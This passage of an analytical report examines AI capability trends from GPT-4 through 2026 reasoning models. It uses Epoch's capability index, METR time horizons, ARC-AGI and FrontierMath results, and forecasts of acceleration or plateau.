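Even with a suitable comparison group, percentiles exaggerate some gains and understate others. In Martínez's estimates for first-time test takers, going from 210 to 240 marks raises a candidate by 8 percentile points, from 270 to 300 by 33, and from 330 to 360 by 9. GPT-4's 85-mark gain took it through the middle range, where percentiles rise fastest. The gain in marks is therefore a better measure of progress, although it depends on the disputed essay scores. Whichever percentile is right, GPT-4 also scored above the usual pass mark of 270, while the earlier model scored below it.

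### Seventeen points or seven

The ECI combines many such tests, but the size of GPT-4's lead still depends on the earlier model chosen for comparison. The table uses Epoch AI's December 2025 edition and its rate of 8.3 points a year for the period before April 2024. The last column uses AI Impacts' method, which converts the lead into years of progress and subtracts the time that had passed since the earlier model.

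| Earlier model | Release | ECI | GPT-4's lead | Time before GPT-4 | How early GPT-4 came |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 24 February 2023 | 109.0 | 16.8 | 18 days | 2 years |
| GPT-3.5 | 15 March 2022 | 118.6 | 7.2 | 1 year | 7 weeks late |

Compared with GPT-3.5, the previous record-holder, GPT-4 made slightly less than a normal year's progress in a year. Its 17-point lead over LLaMA-65B looks like two years' progress but mainly measures how far Meta was behind OpenAI. LLaMA-65B, which Meta released for researchers, scored almost ten points below GPT-3.5, a model nearly a year older.

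The standard index leaves out models from before 2023, so the first models in the September 2026 edition are Meta's LLaMA family. An analyst could easily take a running maximum over the whole table, which would start at LLaMA-65B's 109.7 and show a false jump of 16.5 points to GPT-4, two and a half times the size of the step to o1-mini. Epoch AI avoids this by starting its trend at GPT-4, which it considers the first true frontier model in the data.

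### How far to trust the seven points

The seven-point gain is very uncertain. Epoch AI's interval is 104 to 122 for GPT-3.5 and 115 to 133 for GPT-4. If the two errors were independent, the gain could plausibly be anywhere from about −5 to 23 points, and the upper end would equal nearly three years of progress. The models share some sources of error, so the real range is probably narrower, but a substantial jump is still possible.

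The intervals are wide because few benchmark results exist for early models. Epoch AI had to relax its usual requirements to include models from before 2023, and it advises caution about their scores. Its April 2026 report on acceleration includes only one of these models, using the same GPT-3.5 result to extend the index back to March 2022.

The date of that result is also uncertain, because OpenAI used the name GPT-3.5 for several successive models and Epoch AI takes many of its older scores from developers' own reports. If some of the scores behind the 118.6 came from a version released as late as November 2022, when ChatGPT launched, the seven-point gain would have taken less than four months instead of a year, and GPT-4 would have come about seven months early.

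Another problem is that GPT-4's own score affects the trend used to judge it. The rate of 8.3 points a year depends mainly on the six leaders released before April 2024, and GPT-4 is one of them. The four leaders before GPT-4 don't give a usable trend, because a line through their scores rises by 45 points a year and would have put the frontier above 160 by March 2023. We can instead leave GPT-4 out and draw a line from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3 Opus, which overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. This line rises by only 4.1 points a year, and by that standard GPT-4 came nine months early.

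METR's time horizon data, which go back further, show a rise from about 9 seconds for GPT-3 in May 2020 to 5.4 minutes for GPT-4, a 36-fold increase that Epoch AI considers consistent with the longer trend. The time horizon doubled every six and a half months on average, compared with every seven months over the long run. But a comparison of two models almost three years apart can't show whether the growth between them was steady.

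The only GPT-3.5 model in METR's data has a time horizon of 36 seconds. It came out in September 2023, after GPT-4, so it is at best a proxy for the GPT-3.5 of March 2022. If the two GPT-3.5 models had similar time horizons, the time horizon grew ninefold in the year before GPT-4's release. At one doubling every seven months, that growth would take 22 months, so GPT-4 would have come ten months early. This is some evidence for a jump that the ECI comparison does not show, although the error margins for both models span a factor of about four.

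### The plateau of 2023

For 50 weeks after GPT-4's release, no model in the index scored higher. Claude 3 Opus took the lead on 29 February 2024, by only 0.8 points in the December 2025 edition of the index and 0.3 in the September 2026 edition. At 8.3 points a year, the frontier would have risen by about 8 points in that time.

Other companies made rapid progress while the frontier did not advance. The table lists each model that set a new high among OpenAI's competitors. The scores are from the September 2026 edition, in which GPT-4 has 126.2.

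| Release | Model | Developer | ECI | Points behind GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA-65B | Meta | 109.7 | 16.5 |
| May 2023 | PaLM 2-L | Google | 114.7 | 11.5 |
| July 2023 | Claude 2 | Anthropic | 119.5 | 6.7 |
| August 2023 | Claude Instant | Anthropic | 121.1 | 5.1 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 126.5 | −0.3 |

The starting gap is somewhat too large because Google's original PaLM, which it had not released, was already stronger than LLaMA-65B. PaLM is missing from this edition, but in the December 2025 edition it was 11 points behind GPT-4. Even so, the companies chasing OpenAI closed a gap of more than a year's progress, and an analyst tracking them would have seen 2023 as a year of fast improvement.

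OpenAI did not raise the frontier during the year either. In the September 2026 edition, OpenAI's June 2023 update of GPT-4 scored 121.9, four points below the March version, and GPT-4 Turbo, first released in November, scored 126.0. OpenAI did not beat its March 2023 score until April 2024, with another version of GPT-4 Turbo.

The low score of the June update casts some doubt on both the jump and the plateau. The update may have been weaker, but the difference could also come from the tests. When Epoch AI compared generations of GPT models, it found no results for the March version on several harder benchmarks and used later versions instead. In the December 2025 edition, the June version scores 121.9 and the March version 125.8, with overlapping intervals. If the lower figure were closer to the truth for both, GPT-4 would have been only three points above GPT-3.5. The frontier would then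 have risen by almost five points by the time Claude 3 Opus came out, and there would be no clear jump or plateau.

Easy tests may also have hidden some progress in 2023, because GPT-4 had already nearly saturated GSM8K and two other popular benchmarks. Researchers later tested the same models on harder benchmarks, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

The plateau is less clear on METR's measure. GPT-4 Turbo raised the time horizon from GPT-4's 5.4 minutes in March 2023 to 8.6 minutes in November 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised it to 18.7 minutes in June 2024. Over those 15 months, the time horizon doubled about every eight months, slightly more slowly than the long-run trend, although most of the growth came at the end.

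### A jump and a plateau, or a steady trend?

One way to compare the two descriptions is to draw a straight line from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and measure how far the models between them lie from it. The line rises by 5.0 points a year in the December 2025 edition.

| Model | Release | ECI | Steady line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | 118.6 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 123.6 | +2.2 |
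| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.6 | 128.5 | −1.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.3 | 129.0 | −1.8 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.3 | 129.5 | −1.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 130.0 | 0 |

(The table omits Gemini 1.5 Pro. The December edition gives it 132.3 and a date of May 2024, but the September 2026 edition has separate entries for its May and September versions, and only the September one scores above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.)

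GPT-4 is above the line, Claude 3 Opus is below it, and later models approach it again, which is the pattern a temporary lead would produce. But the largest difference is 2.2 points, far smaller than the uncertainty in GPT-4's score, so the index can't rule out a steady trend.

A jump followed by a plateau better describes the models people could use. A user who switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 got a large improvement at once, then waited almost a year for anything better. A steady trend describes the underlying pace of progress from 2022 to mid-2024 about as well, with GPT-4 perhaps five months early, though other reasonable baselines put it anywhere from slightly late to almost a year early. The evidence for a plateau is stronger than the evidence for an unusual jump because it doesn't depend on the sparse scores from 2022.

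The plateau also affects how large the later acceleration looks. Epoch AI's rate of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models comes from ten record-holders, and GPT-4 strongly influences it because it is the earliest of them by almost a year. Without GPT-4, the rate is 10.8 points a year, much closer to the 14 points a year for reasoning models. Extending that line back to March 2023 gives an expected score of 116, ten points below GPT-4's. To the extent that GPT-4 was an exceptional early lead, less of the later acceleration can be attributed to reasoning models.

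## The first reasoning models of late 2024

OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024 and the full o1 on 17 December. Three days later it showed test results for o3, which it did not release until April 2025. In the September 2026 edition of the ECI, o1-mini and o1 together raised the frontier by 12.7 points.

### Training models to work through a problem

Users could already get better answers from older models by asking them to write out their steps. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its new models to do this well. In this kind of training, a model attempts a mathematics or programming problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and the reasoning that led to correct answers is made more likely.

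According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned through reinforcement learning to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones, and try another approach when the first one failed. Its accuracy on contest mathematics rose smoothly with more of this training and with more time to think before answering.

OpenAI did not publish the details, so the clearest public evidence came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In January 2025 it published R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without examples labelled by people. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) lists R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, the contest that OTIS Mock AIME imitates, as 71%. DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek started from, scored about 40%. R1, which also learned from labelled examples, scored 76%.

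### Large gains in mathematics, small ones elsewhere

OpenAI compared its new models with GPT-4o, its leading model until then. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions, and MATH is a set of competition problems easier than AIME's.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| MATH | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, all questions | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
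| – physics | 59.5% | 89.4% | 92.8% |
| – chemistry | 40.2% | 59.9% | 64.7% |
| – biology | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% |
| MMLU | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

(Average accuracy with a single answer per question. OpenAI ran o1 at its maximum inference compute and published no cost per question.)

More inference compute did not help GPT-4o much on AIME. When OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers to each problem, GPT-4o's score rose from 9% to 13%, while o1's rose from 74% to 83%. o1 reached 93% when a trained scoring function chose among 1,000 answers per problem.

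The small gain on MMLU is partly a ceiling effect, since GPT-4o already scored 88%. But o1 gained less than 8 points in biology, where there was plenty of room for improvement. In log-odds, ln(score/(1 − score)), the gain in physics is about six times the gain in biology. OpenAI asked people to choose between anonymous answers from GPT-4o and o1-preview. These raters preferred o1-preview by a large margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some language tasks.

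### The o3 preview on ARC-AGI-1

The most dramatic result was on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid. Language models had taken four years to improve from 0% to 5%, the score of GPT-4o. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) called o3's result a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". The table gives each system's score on the same 100 non-public puzzles and the number of tokens (word fragments) it processed per puzzle.

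| System | Score | Tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5% | – | – |
| o1, low effort | 20.5% | 7,000 | $0.43 |
| o1, medium effort | 31% | 13,000 | $0.79 |
| o1, high effort | 35% | 22,000 | $1.31 |
| o3 preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | 335,000 | $26 |
| o3 preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | 57 million | $4,560 |
| Public o3, medium effort | 53% | – | – |
| Public o3, high effort | 60.8% | – | $0.50 |

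The costs for the preview are estimates, because OpenAI never sold it. ARC Prize first estimated that the larger run cost about $3,400 per task. *OpenAI’s o3 costs, way, way more than you think* (Gülen, 2025) reported that ARC Prize raised the estimate to around $30,000 in spring 2025. In December 2025, ARC Prize revised it to $4,560, using the price of o3-pro. Paying a person costs about $5 per task.

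Much of the difference between o1 and the preview came from using more tokens. If o1's gain per doubling of tokens had continued to 335,000 tokens, it would have scored about 70%, not far below the preview's 75.7%. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without this training for comparison.

The jump from 5% also depends on how researchers ran the older model. ARC Prize reports that Ryan Greenblatt reached 43% on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o by having it write 2,048 programs per puzzle and testing each one on the worked examples. This was higher than o1's score with single attempts, although o1 used far less computation.

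The public o3 released in April 2025 scored lower on ARC-AGI than the preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort. At high effort, the model answered too few puzzles for a reliable score. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* later reported 60.8% at high effort. OpenAI said the public o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and products, with less inference compute and no direct training on the puzzles. Because several things changed at once, it is impossible to tell which one lowered the score.

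If results are dated by announcement, the ARC-AGI-1 record jumped from 35% to 76% within three days of o1's release. Among publicly available models, OpenAI's scores rose from 5% in May 2024 to 35% in December and 61% by mid-2025, which is still fast progress but in two steps of similar size. The ECI includes only the public version of o3, which scored 147.1 in the September 2026 edition, about a point above the trend for reasoning models.

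Progress on ARC-AGI-1 did not at first carry over to ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize launched in March 2025 with the same format but harder puzzles. The public o3 scored under 3% at low and medium effort, and later 6.5% at high effort.

### FrontierMath

The o3 preview also outscored the public model on FrontierMath. When Epoch AI introduced the benchmark, existing models solved less than 2% of the problems. In December 2024 OpenAI reported just over 25% for the preview, run at high compute settings. Epoch AI tested the public o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. The two tests may also have used different problems, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, since one version of the benchmark had 180 problems and a later one had 290. In Epoch AI's public data, no OpenAI model matched the preview's score until GPT-5 reached 27% in August 2025.

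Fortune (2025) reported that the 25% result also drew criticism because OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI had access to much of the data as well. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it had not explained this arrangement when it announced the partnership, and that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known of OpenAI's role.

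Even if genuine, the 25% score was weaker evidence of mathematical ability than many people assumed. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that o3-mini, a smaller model released in January 2025, came close to the preview's score when it could run Python code. Yet according to the post, o3-mini was not known to be able to solve any recent problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

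Scores from this period are not comparable with recent ones. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Bogaart and colleagues report that the corrected version ranks models similarly but gives them all higher scores.

### One line for each kind of model

The change in late 2024 looks much smaller on the ECI than on AIME or ARC-AGI-1. Epoch AI's rates of 14 and 6 points a year come from two straight lines it fitted in September 2026 to the record-holders among reasoning and non-reasoning models.

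Epoch AI counts every model up to and including GPT-4.5, released on 27 February 2025, as non-reasoning, except o1-preview, o1-mini, o1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It counts every later model as a reasoning model. This misclassifies some models that answer directly, but none of them set a record, so they do not affect the line.

Epoch AI also calculates a 90% prediction interval around each line. It refits the line to 500 resampled versions of the index, then allows for the usual scatter of models around the line. The table compares four models with both trends.

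| Model | ECI | Non-reasoning line | 90% interval for that line | Reasoning line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 135.8 | 132.6 | 127.3–137.7 | 137.3 |
| o1-mini (September 2024) | 136.6 | 132.6 | 127.3–137.7 | 137.3 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 142.7 | 134.3 | 129.0–139.2 | 141.0 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 137.6 | 135.6 | 130.3–140.4 | 143.8 |

Both September models fall within the range for an ordinary non-reasoning record-holder. Only o1 is clearly above it, by 3.5 points. The intervals around the two trend lines overlapped until mid-February 2025, so for five months a new record could have fitted either trend. Analysts at the time would have found it even harder to tell which, because Epoch AI's lines use scores from later releases.

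### The size of the jump

In December 2024, o1 scored 8.4 points above the trend line for non-reasoning models. That line rises by 6.4 points a year, so o1 represented about 1.3 years of progress at once. Without reasoning models, that trend would have reached o1's score in April 2026. Comparing o1 with a single earlier model would require subtracting the time between them, but the trend line already accounts for the time since earlier records.

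A lead of 1.3 years is large in a field where most records last a few weeks, though far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

Of the 8.4 points, 4.7 were a level shift. This was the gap between the reasoning and non-reasoning trend lines when o1-preview and o1-mini came out, equal to about nine months' progress. The faster pace of reasoning models added 2.0 points by December, and the other 1.7 were o1's lead over the reasoning line. The gap between the lines widens by nearly 8 points a year, so by spring 2025 the faster pace had contributed as much as the initial shift.

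These figures depend on GPT-4's early lead. Leaving GPT-4 out makes the trend line for non-reasoning models steeper, and o1 is then 7.5 points above it, which is only about eight months of progress.

### How much was due to reasoning?

Non-reasoning models were also improving faster by then. Their record rose by 3 points a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and by 11 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4.5. GPT-4's early lead explains some of this difference, but reasoning training cannot directly explain why models without it began improving faster.

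The timing raises the same doubt. Epoch AI's best joined break for the ECI falls in April 2024, before o1-preview's release in September, though a jump that month could have pulled the estimate earlier. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* makes a similar argument about time horizons, noting that several models without trained reasoning already lie on the faster trend. In the METR data that Epoch AI used, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a time horizon of 30 minutes, compared with 22 minutes for o1-preview, the first reasoning model. The error margins overlap widely, but o1-preview was clearly not far ahead of other models on this measure.

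Pairs of related models give stronger evidence that reasoning training mattered. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1, which it built from the same base model, 25 days later. In the September 2026 edition, V3 scores 133.1 and R1 scores 139.7, and their 90% intervals do not overlap. The 6.6-point difference equals about a year of progress at the non-reasoning rate. Epoch AI's estimates imply that R1 took only about 18% more total training compute than V3. The reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Qwen3-235B from July 2025 differ by a similar 5.7 points.

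R1's advantage over V3 was smaller on METR's measure, where R1 had a time horizon of 27 minutes and V3 had one of 18. At one doubling every seven months, this gap equals about four months of progress. The size of the boost therefore depends on the tasks, even when the base model is the same.

ARC-AGI-1 is the clearest case of a benchmark where gains in general capability barely raised scores. In mid-2025, ARC Prize scored Grok 3 without long reasoning at 5.5%, hardly better than GPT-4o's 5% a year earlier. Yet Grok 3 has an ECI of 139.1, more than two points above o1-mini and ten above GPT-4o. Whether a model reasoned at length mattered far more on these puzzles than its general capability.

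As Epoch AI notes, "reasoning" combines more inference compute, more reinforcement learning and written-out steps. Training data also changed. The DeepSeek comparison holds the base model fixed but does not separate the effects of these changes. Experiments with GPT-4o suggest that extra inference compute works best when the answers can be checked. Generating thousands of programs greatly raised its score on ARC-AGI, where Greenblatt could test each one on the examples, but voting among 64 answers helped little on AIME.

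Checkable answers also mattered during training, which would explain why the gains were uneven. They were largest in mathematics, physics and coding, and much smaller in biology and some writing tasks. According to ARC Prize, o1 was surprisingly weak in MMLU's professional law category compared with mathematics and logic.

There is strong evidence that reasoning training caused a one-off improvement, but weaker evidence that it caused all of the faster trend. Introducing a method can explain a single jump, but the trend stays faster only if developers keep extending the method. They did so by spending more on reinforcement learning with each generation. Early in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of computing budgets and spending on it could no longer grow so quickly.

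### A forecast of a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, went further. In February 2026 they argued that the data fitted an approaching plateau as well as continued exponential growth. Their explanation was that progress in base models had already begun to level off, and that the introduction of reasoning had hidden this. In their main model, the time horizon h at date t is

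h(t) = γ₁ · b(t) · (1 + γ₂ · r(t))

Here b is the contribution of the base model and r is the contribution of reasoning, which is zero for models that do not reason. Each follows its own S-curve over time, and the constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the scale. The two contributions multiply because reasoning helps little without a capable base model.

A series of S-curves can look exponential for a long time. Well before its midpoint, an S-curve grows almost exponentially, and so does the product of several such curves. The product grows more slowly as each curve levels off, and it stops growing when the last one flattens. New methods can keep the trend going, but only if they arrive before the old ones stop producing gains.

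Ge and colleagues fitted their model to 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. The base curve's midpoint was 21 November 2024, and the reasoning curve's was 6 June 2026. An S-curve is halfway to its ceiling at its midpoint, so reasoning's contribution could at most double after June 2026. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential trend until about 3 July 2026, then flattened.

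The fit was weak evidence for this forecast. Ge and colleagues' curve had an average squared error of 204, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve, but it had more adjustable parameters. METR had also fitted its curve on a log scale, where large errors for the newest models count for less, so Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was not fair. They tested every curve on the same data they had used to fit it. They said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

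They also fitted a single S-curve, which had an error of only 27 and a midpoint of 6 June 2025. Leading models had a time horizon of about 100 minutes at that date, and because the curve fits the data so closely, this implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025 and was not among the 15 models, had a central estimate of 289 minutes. Its error range ran from under two hours to 20 hours, so this estimate alone could not rule out the ceiling.

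According to the website Globaia, METR's longest time horizon in April 2026 was roughly 17 hours. Starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 2.7 hours, a doubling every seven months would have given only about four and a half hours by then. The two-curve forecast was still nearly identical to this exponential trend at that date, so both were much too low. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime and considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable, but these problems are unlikely to explain a nearly fourfold difference.

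The ECI's apparent stall in summer 2026 was brief. By 27 August, the record score, set by Claude Fable 5, was less than a point above the lower end of the reasoning line's prediction interval, but GPT-6 Astra brought the record back to about the trend in September.

Time horizons did not level off either. In November, METR reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, the same tenfold yearly growth that the early-2026 post had described. Four months after the forecasts diverged, neither the predicted plateau nor the milder slowdown had appeared, though the post allowed until 2027 for the slowdown.

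Ge and colleagues could reply that they forecast a plateau only if there was no new breakthrough. A third S-curve for some advance in 2026 would fit the later results. But unless researchers can identify that advance independently of the scores, they could add another curve after every failed forecast, and no benchmark record could contradict the theory.

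## Releases above trend in 2026: Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5.2

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was about five months ahead of the trend of the company's own earlier models. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, was about five months ahead of the ECI trend for the whole industry. The second lead is more surprising, because a company that trails its rivals can jump above its own trend just by catching up.

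### Anthropic's index and its slope ratio

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and the September 2026 edition of the ECI has no score for it. The main evidence about its general ability is Anthropic's own analysis in the model's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic used Epoch AI's method to build a private index, the AECI, from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with ECI scores.

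Anthropic kept only the Claude models that beat all earlier ones, and fitted one line to the scores before a breakpoint and another to the scores after it. Its "slope ratio" is the slope of the later line divided by the slope of the earlier one. Anthropic tried three breakpoints, and the table shows the two that gave the lowest and highest ratios.

| Breakpoint | Pace before (AECI points a year) | Pace after | Slope ratio |
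|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The ratio varies so much because the later line covers only a few months and depends heavily on one model. In the system card for its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic gave a simpler measure, based on a single line through eight Claude models up to Opus 4.6. The line rises by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months of progress at that rate.

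A one-off lead of that size can produce slope ratios like Anthropic's even if the underlying pace never changes. If a line starts on the old trend at Opus 4.5's release and rises to Mythos Preview's score 134 days (0.37 years) later, its slope is the old pace of 13.6 points a year plus 5.8/0.37, or about 29 points a year. That is 2.2 times the old pace. If the line starts at Opus 4.6's release, 61 days before Mythos Preview, the same 5.8-point lead gives a slope 3.6 times the old pace. The slope ratio cannot distinguish a level shift from a slope change until later models extend the second line.

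Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos Preview announcement and was only 1.0 point above the old line. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic openly admitted the new model was weaker than Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 did not raise Anthropic's frontier, so it did not affect the slope ratio.

In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi took Opus 4.7's position on the trend line as evidence that Mythos Preview's lead came from its greater size. This is plausible, since Anthropic released both models in the same month and only Mythos Preview was above the trend. But Opus 4.7 came out too soon to show whether Mythos Preview would speed up Anthropic's later work.

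Anthropic was cautious about the size of the bend. Most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which left the model's score with wide error bars. Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks the greatest uncertainty, because another reasonable selection could have made the model look stronger or weaker. The size of the bend also changed considerably when Anthropic varied the data and the method. Anthropic regularly tracks the internal benchmarks, so its developers may have improved the newest models more on them than on unfamiliar tests.

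### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic tracks the slope because its safety policy sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one. If the slope held steady, such a speedup would be unlikely, but a steeper slope could have other causes. Anthropic concluded that human researchers had produced the gains it could identify. The people involved told Anthropic in interviews that the AI models available at the time had not helped them significantly.

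Anthropic called these interviews its most direct evidence but also the hardest to support publicly, because the details of the research are confidential. It gave external reviewers more information, but other readers have to rely on the company's account of its own work, and the conclusion could affect which safeguards it must adopt.

Its other arguments are easier to check. Any AI help in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so the bend doesn't show how much Mythos Preview itself would speed up research. Technical staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive, but experiments also need computing power, and Anthropic estimated that overall progress would be less than twice as fast. Staff also made several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic investigated and found that the contributions were real but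 smaller or different than first thought. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a human's plan.

Forecasts depend on why these releases were above trend. A single research advance or a move to a larger model would produce a level shift, unless Anthropic could repeat it. AI help with research could produce a slope change, because each better model would help build the next.

### Fable 5 on two lines

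Anthropic's model names make the public evidence easy to misread. On 9 June 2026 the company launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of people who defend computer systems. Anthropic described them as the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos 5. Fable 5 passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Mythos 5 is an upgrade that replaced the earlier Mythos Preview.

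Fable 5's ECI score is therefore a reasonable guide to the general ability of Mythos 5, though it may be slightly low if the safeguards diverted some test questions. Although it isn't a score for Mythos Preview, readers can use it to compare Anthropic's trend with the industry's on the same scale, which they can't do with Anthropic's private index.

The table uses the scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026. The industry line is Epoch AI's trend for record-setting reasoning models. The Anthropic line is a least-squares fit to the six models that raised the company's own record, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The Anthropic line rises by 13.6 points a year, the same rate as Anthropic's private index.

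| Model | Release | ECI | Compared with Anthropic line | Compared with industry line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | −0.3 | −4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | +1.9 | −2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 155.9 | +0.3 | −3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 157.7 | +0.5 | −3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | +4.8 | +0.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | +2.2 | −2.1 |

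Fable 5 was four months ahead of Anthropic's trend but only two weeks ahead of the industry's. Most of its apparent jump came from closing the gap to OpenAI, which had set every earlier record that year. Even its lead over Anthropic's trend is not decisive. That trend is fitted to only six models, so its 90% prediction interval for June extends to 163, just above Fable 5's score.

The same comparison gives a rough idea of how Mythos Preview would have ranked. In April 2026 Anthropic's trend was about three and a half months behind the industry's. If the gap was similar on Anthropic's private benchmarks, then Mythos Preview, which was five months ahead of the company's trend, was about a month and a half ahead of the industry's. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out 16 days after the Mythos Preview announcement, was also about a month and a half ahead of the industry trend. On this estimate,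 Mythos Preview was strong for its date but not far beyond what a rival could soon offer.

Comparing Claude models only with one another is the better way to find out whether Anthropic changed how it builds models, and thezvi argues that it is the correct comparison here. The industry series is more informative for finding out whether an ability arrived earlier than expected. Using a company's own series also makes it easier to find a jump by searching for one. Several companies compete near the frontier, and at any time one of them may be recovering from a slow period, so an analyst who chooses the company after seeing its new model will often find that the model is far above the company's own trend.

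### A larger lead in cybersecurity

Mythos Preview was also well ahead of the industry in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into a separate index covering several developers' models. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

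Some commentators had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equally good at security tasks. Epoch AI gives two reasons for the disagreement. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was indeed close to GPT-5.5, while partners received a much stronger version in April. Several of the first benchmarks used to compare the models were also nearly saturated, so they could not show the difference. Newer, harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym did.

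Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a known vulnerability in software. The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding new ones is less clear. Disclosures of serious vulnerabilities by 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was offering its partners up to $100 million in credits to use the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities with a similar budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily tested software library, had already used several AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability there, and four of its reports were false alarms.

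The index is therefore evidence of a jump in the ability to write exploits, a narrower skill than cybersecurity as a whole. The general ECI damps such narrow jumps and leaves out many of these tests, since Epoch AI built the security index partly from benchmarks outside the general one.

### Fable 5.2 and the September forecast

Unlike Mythos Preview, Fable 5.2 leads the whole industry on the general index. Bogaart and colleagues put its ECI at 174, compared with 169 for the previous record-holder, GPT-6 Astra. In September, before either model was on the index, Epoch AI projected its trend for reasoning models. That line gives 168 for 9 November, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174.

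Fable 5.2 scored six points above the central forecast, which would not reach that score until about mid-April 2027. We can't tell whether the score was outside the interval, because the interval ends at 173.9 (to one decimal place) and the published score of 174 is rounded, so it could be anything from 173.5 to 174.5.

Epoch AI also changed its method between the forecast and the score. The new version keeps the logistic curve and the two reference scores but allows noise to vary from benchmark to benchmark. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. So it probably can't explain a six-point lead, but it could easily move Fable 5.2 across the edge of the interval.

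The effect could also be larger than average for Fable 5.2, because it is far above both reference models. If the new method stretches the scale by 4%, a model 24 points above GPT-5 gains about a point. Perfect scores add to the uncertainty, as Tim H pointed out. Epoch AI now treats 100% as 99.9%. On the ARC-AGI benchmark, which has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, a score of 99% by itself implies an ECI of about 167, and 99.9% about 178. The effect on the final score is much smaller because the index combines many benchmarks, but it grows as a model saturates more of them.

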